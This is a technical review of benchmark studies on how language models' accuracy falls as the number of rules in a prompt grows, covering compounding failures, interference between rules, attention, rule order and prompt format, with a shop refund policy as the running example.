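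All-rules accuracy fell to 0.5% at 80 rules, where only four of the 800 essays kept every rule (three by Gemini 3.5 Flash and one by Qwen 27B), and to zero at 120 and 160 rules. The list's format and its place in the prompt did not change this, although they did affect per-rule accuracy in some models.

The results with ten rules make it possible to estimate how much of the collapse is due to multiplication. Suppose a model keeps all ten rules in a share A of its essays. If failures are independent and each rule stays as easy to follow as before, the share of essays that keep all N rules should be:

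predicted all-rules accuracy = A^(N/10)

Claude Sonnet 5 kept all ten rules in 93.8% of its essays, which corresponds to 99.4% accuracy on each rule. For 80 rules, the formula gives 0.938^8, so about 60% of essays would keep them all. The next table compares such predictions with actual results.

| Model | 10 rules, actual | 40 rules, predicted | 40 rules, actual | 80 rules, predicted | 80 rules, actual |
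|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 77% | 23.8% | 60% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 71% | 31.2% | 51% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 52% | 11.9% | 27% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 28% | 10.0% | 8% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 12% | 9.4% | 1% | 0.6% |

For Qwen 27B, multiplication predicts nearly the whole decline. For the two strongest models, it predicts that about half or more of the essays would still follow all 80 rules, but almost none did. The predictions are probably too low, because the five permanent rules are harder than the rules about words. The permanent rules make up half of a ten-rule prompt but only 6% of an 80-rule prompt, so the average rule gets easier as the list grows. This change in the mix of rules may hide some load effect even in Qwen 27B.

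Again assuming independent failures, accuracy on each rule would only have to fall from 99.4% to about 96.5% to produce Claude Sonnet 5's 23.8% at 40 rules. A drop of three points would be hard to see in a chart of per-rule accuracy, but over 40 rules it cuts all-rules accuracy from 77% to 24%.

Eliav also scored the five permanent rules separately and found the same collapse by 80 rules. Having more rules to break can't explain this, since the score covers the same five rules at every count. Claude Sonnet 5 must have followed all five in at least 93.8% of its ten-rule essays. The length limit is the most likely cause, because a longer list of required words is harder to fit within the word count. If so, much of the drop in accuracy here comes from the essay becoming harder to write, and a list of unrelated rules would cause a smaller drop.

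With 40 or more rules, some of Gemini 3.5 Flash's responses contained no essay, only the end of what looked like its own check of the rules. Such a response breaks many rules at once, so the assumption that rules fail independently fits this model poorly.

Eliav recommends redesigning a prompt once it reaches about 40 rules, for instance by splitting the rules over several steps. That is too late for a product that must follow every rule. With 20 rules of this kind, the best of the five models followed them all in 82.5% of its essays, and with 40 rules, none did so in as many as a third.

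### Rules that do not affect one another

Required words also become harder to include as the list grows, because they must all fit into one coherent report. As Kutomanov argues, a lower score may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of writing the report, not just the number of rules.

Kutomanov's word-replacement test removes this difficulty. A typical rule is "lake -> stone", which means the model must replace every "lake" in a text with "stone". The text is a random sequence of one-syllable nouns in lines of ten. The rules come from a vocabulary of 2,220 such nouns, each of which the models process as a single token. A program works out the one correct answer and compares the model's output with it word by word.

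The design isolates the effect of the number of rules. Each rule concerns only its own word, and no replacement word has a rule of its own, so there are no chains such as replacing lake with stone and then stone with fish. The text has no meaning, so the model doesn't have to make the new words fit. The program chooses the words at random for each list, so the rules in long lists are no harder on average than those in short ones.

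Kutomanov tested one model, GPT-4o mini, on 2,958 prompts with 1 to 256 word-replacement rules, which required 642,430 replacements. A statistical analysis separated the effect of the number of rules from the effects of the text's length, each word's position and the share of the text's vocabulary that had to change. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text had to change. In all nine prompts with 256 rules, the output lost its structure entirely and no longer matched the lines of the original text.

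The analysis measures accuracy in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of a correct replacement. Each doubling of the number of rules lowered the log-odds by about 0.43 when the other factors stayed the same. At that rate, a replacement that the model makes correctly 99% of the time with one rule would be correct about 83% of the time with 128 rules, after seven doublings. Neither clashes between rules nor a harder writing task can explain this load effect.

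The share of words that had to change affected accuracy even more than the number of rules did. With eight rules, GPT-4o mini got about half of the replacements right when the text contained only the eight words to be replaced, but nearly all of them right when a longer text contained 64 different words. Going from rare replacements to replacing every word lowered the log-odds by about 9, while going from one rule to 128 lowered them by about 3.

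The limit of 37 or 38 rules is also based on per-rule accuracy. If 37 rules each applied once, and the model had a 95% chance of following each one independently of the others, it would follow all 37 about 15% of the time.

GPT-4o mini is a small model from July 2024, so its limit is weak evidence about current models. But IFScale tested the same model, which allows a comparison between tasks. In that test, it included 94% of the words from a list of 10 and 66% from a list of 50. At 95% accuracy, it can therefore follow about 37 rules when replacing words in a meaningless text, but fewer than 10 when working words into a business report.

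### Why one limit is near six and another near 5,000

The gap is far larger for GPT-5.5. Vasileva found that its all-rules accuracy fell below 50% at seven demanding rules, while Arize found that it included 99% of 5,000 required words. The other three models in Arize's rerun also did far better on required words than on demanding rules, so most of the gap must come from differences between the tests.

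The number of rules a model appears able to follow depends partly on the measure. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words lacks about 50, so it fails under all-rules accuracy. If failures are independent, a model would need 99.986% accuracy on each word to have an even chance of including all 5,000. The same change of measure would lower the older limits too. Gemini 2.5 Pro included 99.6% of 50 words and 98.4% of 100, which would give complete reports about 82% and 20% of the time. Its all-rules accuracy would then drop below 50% somewhere between 50 and 100 words, well before the point where its per-rule accuracy starts to fall.

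The measure doesn't explain the whole drop, because GPT-5.5 also kept a much smaller share of the demanding rules, 80% when it had eight of them. These rules are harder even when given alone. In tests by Harada and colleagues, GPT-4o succeeded 98% of the time when its only rule was to include certain keywords, but 73% of the time when its only rule concerned the number of sentences. If failures are independent and accuracy on each rule stays the same, all-rules accuracy stays above 50% for up to 34 rules as easy as the keyword rule, but for only two as hard as the sentence-count rule. The average model in Vasileva's test kept a single rule 72% of the time, so under the same assumptions its all-rules accuracy would fall below 50% at three rules.

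Several rules can also constrain the same feature of the output. In Vasileva's test, one wrong sentence count can break several rules, whereas leaving out one required word doesn't break the rule requiring another.

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested models on up to 20 rules drawn at random from a pool of 22, and deliberately left in contradictions on the grounds that real prompts contain them. Per-rule accuracy was about 96% with one rule. With 20, it was 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. One rule requires the whole response to be in JSON, a strict data format, which makes nine of the other rules impossible to follow. A set of 20 omits only two rules from the pool, so about nine in ten such sets contain the JSON rule and at least seven rules that contradict it. In those sets, a model that ignores the JSON rule can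 still follow most of the others, while one that follows it must break at least a third of the set. The scores therefore depend heavily on which rules a model breaks when they conflict, as well as on how many it can handle.

The last difference is how much the model can write. A business report can grow with its list of required words, so a model can include more of them by writing more. Vasileva's rules often fix the length of the text at a few dozen words, and Eliav's essays have to stay within a set length range. Length also becomes a limit in the word tests, but at much higher rule counts. Claude 3.5 Haiku's reports had space for about 40 required words, and both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had problems with output length on the longest lists.

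The shop's refund reply is short, like the texts in Vasileva's test, but its six applicable rules barely affect one another, as in the other kind of test. A limit of six or seven rules, which comes from tests of sentence counts and letter bans, is therefore probably too pessimistic for it. The limit of 5,000 words is too optimistic, because the shop's model has to work out which rules apply and a single wrong refund matters.

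## Do rules interfere with one another, or do small failure rates multiply?

Either accumulation or interference could explain why accuracy falls as rules are added. Under *accumulation*, rules fail independently, so their separate success rates multiply. If a model follows each of two rules 90% of the time when given that rule alone, it should follow both 81% of the time when given them together. It makes no difference which rules share a prompt, and only better per-rule accuracy helps. Under *interference*, particular pairs of rules are hard to satisfy together, so the same model might follow both only 50% of the time. A company could then raise accuracy by finding those pairs and rewriting or separating them.

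Accuracy on a rule can also fall because the list is long, even when no two rules conflict. Testing only for conflicting pairs will miss this effect.

### Do rules fail in the same responses?

Vasileva looked for interference by checking which rules fail together. The measure is the phi coefficient (φ), a correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes:

φ = [P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)] / √[P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B))]

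P(A) is the share of responses that keep rule A, P(B) is the share that keep rule B, and P(A and B) is the share that keep both. If failures are independent, φ is zero. It is positive if the two rules tend to hold or fail together, and negative if keeping one tends to go with breaking the other. If a model keeps each rule half the time, it keeps both in 25% of responses when φ is zero, 37.5% when φ is 0.5, and 12.5% when φ is −0.5.

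Vasileva calculated φ for 601 of the 630 possible pairs, comparing only prompts with the same number of rules and excluding prompts with fewer than four. Each pair's φ is the median across models. These values averaged +0.067, and 54% were within 0.05 of zero.

The strongest links are between rules that depend on the same feature of the output. For example, φ was 0.501 for a rule that sets the number of sentences and one that makes their first letters spell a word. The word also fixes the number of sentences, so a response with the wrong number breaks both rules. The other two pairs near 0.5 concern document format and the numbers in the text. Among all pairs that share a feature, the average size of φ was 0.113, about twice the 0.058 for other pairs. Vasileva concludes that failures accumulate almost independently, apart from these shared features.

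Vasileva also concludes that no choice of rules can soften the decline, because only one pair had a φ below −0.05. This gets the sign wrong. It is a positive φ that would soften the decline, because it means that both rules hold together more often than independence predicts. The scarcity of clearly negative values does suggest that models seldom keep one rule at the expense of another. But anything that spoils a whole response raises φ, which could hide a mild trade-off.

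Interference can also leave φ at zero. Suppose a model follows rule B 90% of the time alongside most rules but only 50% of the time alongside rule A. If B fails equally often whether or not the response follows A, φ is zero, even though adding A lowers B's accuracy by 40 percentage points. Detecting this would require comparing B's accuracy in prompts with and without A. The weak correlations also describe only rules that Vasileva's program had already found compatible.

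### Why 5.7% and not 0.08%

With eight rules, average per-rule accuracy was 40.7%. If all failures were independent, and all models and rules were alike, models would follow all eight rules 0.407^8, or 0.08%, of the time. The actual figure was 5.7%, about 75 times as high.

Part of the gap comes from averaging over unequal models. Suppose one model keeps 80% of its rules and another keeps none. Their average is 40%, which gives 0.07% when raised to the eighth power. But the first model would keep all eight rules in 17% of its responses, so the average across both models is about 8%. For Vasileva's 15 models, raising each model's per-rule accuracy to the eighth power before averaging gives 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 accounts for three-quarters of that.

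Rules of unequal difficulty widen the gap only if easy rules tend to appear in the same prompts. Suppose a model always follows half of all rules and never follows the other half. It will follow both of two rules drawn at random from a large pool a quarter of the time, which matches the prediction of 0.5². Screening for compatibility could group easy rules together, because it rejects some combinations far more often than others.

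Weak correlations also add up, since eight rules form 28 pairs. The third row below uses the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model, with a φ of 0.067 for every pair.

| Method, for eight rules | All-rules accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average per-rule accuracy to the eighth power | 0.08% |
| Each model separately, then averaged | 1.5% |
| The same, with a φ of 0.067 between all rules | about 2.7% |
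| Actual result | 5.7% |

Failures that affect a whole response probably explain some of the remainder. DeepSeek V4 Pro left out the answer markers in 27% of its responses, which made many rules fail at once. Refusals have the same effect. The median φ doesn't show such failures because only a few models produce many of them.

Failures also cluster within the strongest models. When given six rules, GPT-5.5 followed 85.8% of them. If failures were independent, it would have followed all six 40% of the time. It actually did so at least 50% of the time, since its all-rules accuracy first fell below 50% at seven rules. For Claude Opus 4.7 with five rules, the estimate assuming independence is 33%, and the actual accuracy was at least 50%. Multiplying per-rule rates therefore somewhat underestimates all-rules accuracy, provided that the rates come from prompts of the same length.

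A test of retries also suggests that some prompts are consistently harder than others. Vasileva let three models attempt each prompt five times and counted a success if at least one attempt followed every rule. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the success rate would be 1 − (1 − p)^5. This formula predicts gains of up to 51 to 54 points, but the largest actual gains were 22 to 24 points. The models tended to fail the same prompts repeatedly, either because the rules were hard to combine or because one rule was too hard for the model even on its own.

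### How much of the loss is multiplication?

Vasileva describes the collapse as a consequence of arithmetic. This leaves out the fall in per-rule accuracy, which even perfectly independent failures wouldn't explain.

The next table separates the two effects, assuming independent failures. The fourth column shows the all-rules accuracy that multiplication alone would produce, and the fifth adds the load effect.

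| Model | Per-rule, 1 rule | Per-rule, 8 rules | All 8 rules, at the 1-rule rate | All 8 rules, at the 8-rule rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 88% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% | 50.2% | 17% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2% | 41.2% | 1% | 0.1% |

For Llama 3.1 70B, compounding single-rule failures are enough to bring all-rules accuracy close to zero. For GPT-5.5, they account for 12 percentage points of the predicted loss, and the load effect accounts for another 71. As models get better at following single rules, the load effect becomes the larger source of loss.

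### Soft conflicts

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, attribute part of the drop in accuracy as rules are added to interference between rules. Their benchmark, ScaledIF, attaches ten rules to each of 538 questions from IFEval, then removes rules at random to make versions with eight, six, four and two. A program prevents the rules from contradicting each other outright. The best of the five models tested, Llama 3.3 70B, followed 88% of the rules when given two and 66% when given ten.

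The IBM researchers define a *soft conflict* as a pair of rules that is difficult, but not impossible, to follow together. An example is writing at least 300 words without repeating any word. To measure soft conflict in a prompt, they split its rules into pairs. They give the model the original question with just one pair of rules, collect several responses, and count those that break at least one of the two. They repeat this for every pair and combine the counts:

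conflict score = (1/k) × Σ cᵢⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j

Here k is the number of rules in the prompt and cᵢⱼ is the count for rules i and j. The sum includes each pair twice, once in each order. The published averages are consistent with the count being a share of responses. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B, with an added column for the average score per pair. The correlation is with per-rule accuracy after the model revised its responses.

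| Rules | Conflict score | Score per pair | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | −0.79 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.22 | −0.63 |
| 6 | 1.17 | 0.23 | −0.46 |
| 8 | 1.59 | 0.23 | −0.42 |
| 10 | 2.03 | 0.23 | −0.37 |

The score rises because of its formula, though Elder and colleagues take the rise as a sign that longer lists contain more inherent conflict. A list of k rules has k(k − 1) ordered pairs, and the formula divides the sum over those pairs by k. The score is therefore k − 1 times the average for one pair, which stays near 0.23 as the list grows. One could defend the formula on the grounds that each rule in a list of ten has nine others to clash with, but the score would rise even if no two rules conflicted, as long as the model sometimes broke a rule.

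The score also mixes conflict with difficulty, because it counts any failure in a pair. A rule the model breaks half the time on its own will give every pair it belongs to a score of about 0.5 or more. With two rules, Llama 3.3 70B followed each one 88% of the time on average. If those failures were independent, at least one rule would fail in 1 − 0.88², or 22.6%, of responses, which is nearly the whole score of 0.24. To isolate conflict, researchers would have to measure each rule alone and subtract the failures those rates predict, but ScaledIF starts at two rules.

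The strong correlation at two rules is nearly circular, since the score and the accuracy both reflect how often the model breaks either of the same two rules on the same question. At ten rules, a correlation of −0.37 means the score accounts for only about 14% of the variation in accuracy. Elder and colleagues suggest that the link weakens because some conflicts involve three or more rules, such as limits on total words, sentences and words per sentence, and because models may also struggle with more rules for reasons unrelated to conflict.

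The score does rise with real conflict. When the researchers switched off the safeguards against contradictions, the average at ten rules rose by 18%. Still, the study doesn't show how much of the fall from 88% to 66% comes from soft conflict. The test by Harada and colleagues has a clearer example, a probable clash between a 79-character line limit and a licence notice with longer lines. It shows that one pair can ruin a prompt, but not how common such pairs are.

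### Rules that a correct answer already satisfies

Some effects of adding rules appear even when the rules don't contradict each other. Kutomanov's word replacements showed this for a meaningless text. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, tested it on real tasks in maths, programming and question answering. They selected tasks that a model had already solved and derived five rules from each successful answer, one each about its method, length, style, keywords and structure. For instance, if the solution used two linear equations, a rule could require that method. They then gave the model the same task with the five rules added.

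Each model had already solved every task with an answer that satisfied the rules, so it should have been able to do so again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 97% of the maths problems, 93% of the programming tasks and 85% of the questions that required combining several facts. GPT-4.1 mini solved only 51% of the programming tasks, although it followed 91% of the rules in IFEval. Most of the loss in accuracy came with the first few rules, after which accuracy levelled off.

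Some of these failures would have happened without the rules, because a model that solves a problem once may fail it on a second attempt. As a control, Qi and colleagues lengthened the maths problems by rewording them, without adding rules, and six models solved 93% to 98% of them. With the rules, the same models solved 86% to 91%, so the rules lowered each model's maths score by between 3 and 8 points. The control doesn't cover programming, so the larger losses there may overstate the rules' effect.

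These scores measure whether the model solved the task, not whether it followed the rules. They suggest that rules can interfere with the task as well as with one another. Kutomanov cites a more extreme result from Mittal (2026), in which a rule about the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on arithmetic word problems from 93% to 27%. A refund policy could likewise make a model worse at calculating the refund, even if every rule in it is sensible.

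### Attention spread over many rules

The models in these studies are transformers, a type of neural network that writes one token at a time. For each new token, the network uses a process called *attention* to assign weights to the earlier tokens and combine information from them using those weights. Each set of weights adds up to one, so a longer list of rules leaves a smaller average share for each rule.

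*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a reasoning framework worked in a 10-line prompt but lost its effect in a 60-line one. The framework has the model set out the situation, task, action and result in order. The paper suggests that instructions that are easier to act on, such as a limit of 30 words, drew the model's attention away from the framework.

The rule that matters can keep its share of attention even as the average share shrinks. The network gives each earlier token a score and weights it in proportion to the exponential of that score. For one item to receive half the total weight when n other items all have the same lower score, its score must exceed theirs by ln n. Going from 10 other items to 100 therefore only doubles the required lead, from 2.3 to 4.6. Whether a model achieves that lead depends on its training.

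Too little attention to the rules may cause a model to break them, and too much may cause it to get the task wrong. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) compared responses written with and without a reasoning step. Where reasoning made rule-following worse, attention to the rules was generally lower while the model wrote its answer. Qi and colleagues found more attention to the rules in responses that got the task wrong than in successful ones. The two results are compatible because they concern different errors. Both studies measured attention directly, but neither correlation proves that attention was the cause.

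Experiments that change attention directly are better evidence. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, adjusted the share of attention given to parts of a prompt that users had marked. This improved rule-following on several tasks with multiple instructions, in models of different sizes. *Instruction Following by Principled Attention Boosting of Large Language Models* proposes a theory in which instructions compete with patterns in the rest of the text and extra attention favours the instructions. It also warns against boosting attention too much, which fits the finding that failed tasks can involve too much attention to the rules.

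### Attention to rules that do not apply

Most rules in a company policy don't apply to the case in hand, but they may still interfere with the ones that do. In *Attend to the Active*, Lv, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied prompts with several sub-tasks, only one of which should be active at a time. For example, a prompt might give one instruction for complaints and another for praise. The inactive sub-task can still draw the model's attention and affect its output.

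Their method first finds the sub-tasks and blocks attention between those that exclude each other. At each step of writing, it identifies the active sub-task, mainly from where the model's attention is concentrated, and suppresses attention to the others. It doesn't change the model's parameters. According to Vasileva's summary of the paper, accuracy fell from 60% to 48% as the number of sub-tasks increased, and the method recovered 6 to 10 points.

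This is some of the most relevant evidence on the shop's 194 inapplicable rules. It suggests that rules can do harm even when they don't apply, and that blocking them helps. But Lv and colleagues' method also uses the prompt's structure to decide which sub-task may come next, so part of the gain may come from that extra information. Rules in a real policy are also often harder to separate. For instance, a rule about identity checks may apply to refunds, address changes and account closures.

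### Confusion with earlier, similar items

The next explanation comes from research on human memory, where *proactive interference* occurs when something learned earlier disrupts the recall of something newer. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested language models for a similar effect. Each prompt contained a series of updates to categories such as "visual art" and "tools". Visual art might be Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat, with updates to other categories in between. The model then had to give the latest value for each category.

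Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. With few updates, the models' wrong answers were mostly values from just before the correct one. As updates increased, the models returned much older values and eventually words that had never appeared. Telling them to ignore earlier values helped only a little. Larger models lost less accuracy, but a larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in) made no significant difference.

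Longer prompts can't explain the whole decline. In one experiment, Wang and Sun kept 46 categories and the same number of updates in every prompt and changed only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly 100% of individual values right when it had to report two categories and less than 5% when it had to report 46. Multiplying small failure rates can't explain this drop either, because each value was scored separately. The drop comes from the number of items the model has to handle at once.

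The test is harder than following a typical policy. Even its lighter version has 125 updates per category, or 5,750 in all. Each new value also replaces the previous one, whereas the clauses of a policy usually all remain valid, each under different conditions. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Still, a shop with return windows of 30 days for most goods, 14 for sale items and 60 for business accounts gives a model similar opportunities for confusion, as the basketball rules in *RuleArena* did.

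According to Kutomanov, Gong and Zhang trained small transformers to identify whether an item in a sequence matched the one n steps earlier. Attention became more dispersed as n increased, which Gong and Zhang linked to the models' limited memory capacity. If the same holds for large models, diluted attention and memory interference may be partly the same problem.

### Overlapping internal representations

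Interference between particular rules could also begin in how a model represents their content. Researchers often treat a concept inside a model as a direction in a space with many dimensions. A model can store more concepts than it has dimensions, an arrangement known as *superposition*, but some of the directions then lie close together. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, asked whether this overlap predicts which concepts a model will fail to combine. They measured it as follows:

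interference = maxᵢ (1/n) × Σⱼ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

The vectors a₁ to aₙ are the directions for the concepts. The cosine is zero for two directions at right angles and one for identical directions, so the formula finds the direction that overlaps most with the rest.

Lu and colleagues tested the measure on simple commands that combine words such as "jump" and "twice", on questions that require two facts, and on factual questions in several languages. Models combined concepts reliably when the concepts' directions were nearly at right angles and failed more often when they were closer together. The researchers could rank combinations by likely difficulty without running the model on them.

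None of these tests involved following a list of rules. If the finding also applies to rules, a model should have more trouble with two rules about similar things, such as refunds to a card and refunds as store credit, than with two unrelated ones. Vasileva's correlations neither support nor exclude this, because the rules in that test concern form and wording more than business content, and φ can fail to show that one rule lowers accuracy on another.

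## Do position, wording, prompt length and reasoning change how many rules are kept?

When a company adds rules to a prompt, some rules usually end up further from the start of the list, the text gets longer, and the model often has more work to do besides following rules. Any of these changes could lower accuracy, and the company may find it easier to fix some of them than to cut rules.

### Early and late rules in a long list

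In the IFScale test, a model must write a business report containing up to 500 required words, each of which counts as a rule. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* divides the error rate in the last third of the list by the error rate in the first third. A ratio of 2 means the model broke late rules twice as often as early ones. With few rules, the two error rates were almost equal. The ratio peaked at around 150 to 200 rules, then fell in every model, mostly to between 1.0 and 1.5 at 300 rules or more.

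That shrinkage is partly due to the ratio's upper limit. If a model misses 70% of the early words, the ratio can't exceed 1.43, because the model can't miss more than 100% of the late ones. With 500 words, GPT-4o missed about 85% overall, so its ratio had little room to rise. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only 31%, so the limit doesn't explain its smaller bias. The ratio can also make a small difference look large. With 100 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 1.6%, and a ratio of 2 at that level would mean missing roughly 1% of early words and 2% of late ones.

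One possible cause is that most language models process text in one direction. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained small models to recall lists of items. A one-directional model recalled the first items best, while T5, which reads its input in both directions, had no such preference. Recalling a list is simpler than following rules, though. The direction of the bias also varies between models. Kutomanov reports that Li and colleagues gave models 3 to 20 required words and found that GPT-4 favoured early words while Llama 3 8B favoured late ones.

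The peak at 150 to 200 rules was also found in 2025 models. If the bias is strongest where a model begins to struggle, it should now peak in much longer lists, since Arize found that newer models can include about ten times as many words.

### Putting the hardest rules first

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested whether the order of difficulty matters. They combined 200 tasks with sets of seven rules and wrote each prompt in 12 different orders, for a total of 24,000 prompts. They took a rule's difficulty from how often models broke that type of rule, and scored each order as follows:

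order score = (pairs with the harder rule first − pairs with the easier rule first) / all pairs

The score is 1 when the rules run from hardest to easiest and −1 when they run from easiest to hardest. Seven rules form 21 pairs, so swapping two adjacent rules in the hardest-first order lowers the score to 19/21, or 0.90.

Llama 3 8B followed 53.3% of rules when the easiest came first and 61.0% when the hardest came first. The share of cases in which it followed every rule rose from 2.0% to 3.5%. Its gains varied greatly by type of rule. Qwen2.5 7B's per-rule accuracy rose by about 5 points, while order made a clear difference for the larger Llama 3 70B only with nine rules.

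| Type of rule | Easiest first | Hardest first |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the response | 28.2% | 67.1% |
| Punctuation | 23.3% | 53.1% |
| Capital or small letters | 49.6% | 59.2% |
| Keywords | 68.6% | 77.2% |
| Format | 71.1% | 78.0% |
| Length | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| Start or end of the response | 62.9% | 57.4% |
| Content | 81.2% | 74.6% |

Language and punctuation rules made up a seventh of the rules but produced almost two-thirds of the net gain. A general bias towards early rules doesn't explain the table, because length rules barely improved after moving to the front as hard rules, while keyword and format rules improved despite moving back as easy ones. Rules that shape the whole response, such as which language to use, may benefit most from coming first, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

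Order mattered more when the rules arrived one at a time over several messages. In that setting, both Llama 3 models gained about 25% when the hardest rules came first. This figure doesn't apply to a single prompt, although Vasileva cites it as a general effect of order.

### Reconciling the results on position

In Vasileva's test, which gave models two to twelve rules in random order, a rule's position had almost no relation to whether the models followed it. The correlation averaged 0.029 in absolute value, and was positive for some rule counts and negative for others. The strongest correlation was −0.073, with five rules.

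Correlations this small can still hide a useful difference. With five rules, models followed about half of them, so the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail result is about 0.5, while that of the positions 1 to 5 is 1.41. If Vasileva calculated the correlation from individual results, the gap between the first and last rule is:

0.073 × (0.5 / 1.41) × 4 = 0.10

That gap is 10 percentage points, and an average correlation of 0.029 corresponds to a gap of about 4 points. These gaps are about as large as the gains Zeng and colleagues found in single prompts, but their direction keeps changing, so they don't favour any particular position.

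The studies also measured different things. In a shuffled list, hard rules come first about as often as they come last, so if an early position helps hard rules and hurts easy ones, the two effects can cancel out. Averaging over 15 models could also cancel opposite biases. IFScale found little bias with short lists too, so its results agree with Vasileva's where the two overlap. Whether sorting rules by difficulty helps current models is uncertain, because the models tested in *Order Matters* date from 2024 or earlier.

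### Format, placement and wording

Eliav wrote the same rules in four formats: markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists), unformatted text, continuous prose and a table. Eliav put the rules either in the system prompt or in the user's message, before the request for an essay. The next table shows how two of these choices changed per-rule accuracy, in percentage points, when there were 160 rules.

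| Model | Markdown instead of unformatted text | User's message instead of system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +1.2 | no clear difference |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.8 | −8.7 |
| Qwen 27B | −0.7 | −1.8 |
| Qwen 35B | −4.8 | +5.1 |

Markdown had no reliable advantage, and the only sizable, consistent effect was that Qwen 35B did better with unformatted text. Placement usually mattered more, but the same change helped two models and hurt two others. A company therefore can't assume that the best placement for one model will be best for another, even within a family such as the two Qwen models.

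Gemini 3.5 Flash also did badly with two of the formats. With 80 rules, its accuracy was 15 points lower with a table than with unformatted text, and 11 points lower with prose. For the other models, the differences were at most 2.5 points. Many of Gemini's failures were responses with no essay, so the format seems to have disrupted the whole response.

Wording can matter too. Kutomanov describes a test by Dong and colleagues that presents each task in several close variants, such as a paraphrase or a version with a distracting addition. A model gets credit only if it succeeds on all of them. Scores fell by as much as 61.8% from the usual IFEval result, and by 18.3% for GPT-5, the most robust model. Some of this drop again comes from multiplication, since even a model that usually succeeds has several chances to fail. Still, a company that tests only one phrasing of each customer request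 will probably overestimate the model's accuracy.

### A second task in the same prompt

A refund assistant has to calculate amounts and look up orders while it follows its rules. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) measured how such extra work affects rule-following. The test uses 90 prompts from IFEval, each a writing task with a format rule, and adds another task after each prompt. The table shows how often three models followed the format rule.

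| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| One trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| One maths problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Five maths problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| Summary of a news article | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

Accuracy fell most on rules about the end of the response. With one maths problem added, DeepSeek's accuracy on a required closing phrase fell by 50 points, although this figure comes from only six prompts. Accuracy hardly fell on bans on commas or particular words.

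Many of these failures, which Mittal describes as forgetting, may instead come from different readings of what the rule covers. One prompt asks for a rap song that ends with "Peace!" and has no words after it, then asks for a summary of an article. o4-mini ended the song correctly and then wrote the summary, as a person might well do, but this counted as a failure. Mittal inspected 187 failures in which the model completed the added task correctly, and classified 169 of them as cases where it followed the rule in one part of the response but not throughout.

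Mittal also reports that a reminder restored accuracy to between 90% and 100%. The new prompt put the rule under a prominent heading and ended with a request to follow all the formatting instructions. But it also dropped the original writing task. That left the model with one task instead of two and made it less ambiguous what the rule covered, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reminder alone.

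A follow-up test gives a fairer comparison because it adds or removes only the closing sentence, which never repeats the rules. With one to five rules, the sentence raised all-rules accuracy by an average of 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. In some conditions accuracy fell by 20 points or more, but each condition had only ten prompts, so those drops reflect just two or three responses.

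In the same follow-up, all-rules accuracy averaged over the three models was 94% with one rule and three maths problems, 72% with five rules and no maths, and 58% with five rules and three maths problems. If the maths lowered accuracy on each rule by 6%, accuracy with five rules would be 0.72 × 0.94⁵, or 53%, compared with the 58% observed. A small loss from a harder task therefore compounds across rules much as the load effect does.

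Rules can also interfere with the task. In Mittal's most striking example, o4-mini's maths accuracy fell from 93% to 27%, but this compares one problem without a format rule to three problems with the rule, so the drop can't be attributed to the rule alone. On a single problem, the rule lowered accuracy from 93% to 86%. With the rule, accuracy was twice as high on five problems (54%) as on three, so something other than the number of problems must also have affected the result.

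### More text or more rules?

At 30 words each, the shop's 200 rules would total 6,000 words, or roughly 8,000 tokens. Current models can find facts in much longer texts. In a second experiment, Eliav gave models an invented reference work and asked about details in it. With up to 64,000 tokens of text, they answered at least 98% of the questions correctly in every format. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 38% on unformatted text but stayed above 80% in the other formats. Claude Sonnet 5 scored between 67% and 87% at 512,000 tokens, and many of its errors were statements that it lacked enough information.

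Finding a rule is harder when the customer's words don't match it. A customer who writes "these pinch my toes" may need a clause headed "returns of worn goods". NoLiMa, a 2025 test that Kutomanov summarises, removes the words shared by a question and the passage that answers it. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models scored less than half their short-text scores. Newer models may do better, but simple fact-finding tests probably understate the difficulty of using a long policy.

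In Wang and Sun's test, accuracy fell as the number of items grew, even when the prompt length was fixed. Accuracy also fell with more rules in Kutomanov's test, where the texts ranged from 20 to 10,240 words. Qi and colleagues found that longer wording alone did little harm to maths scores.

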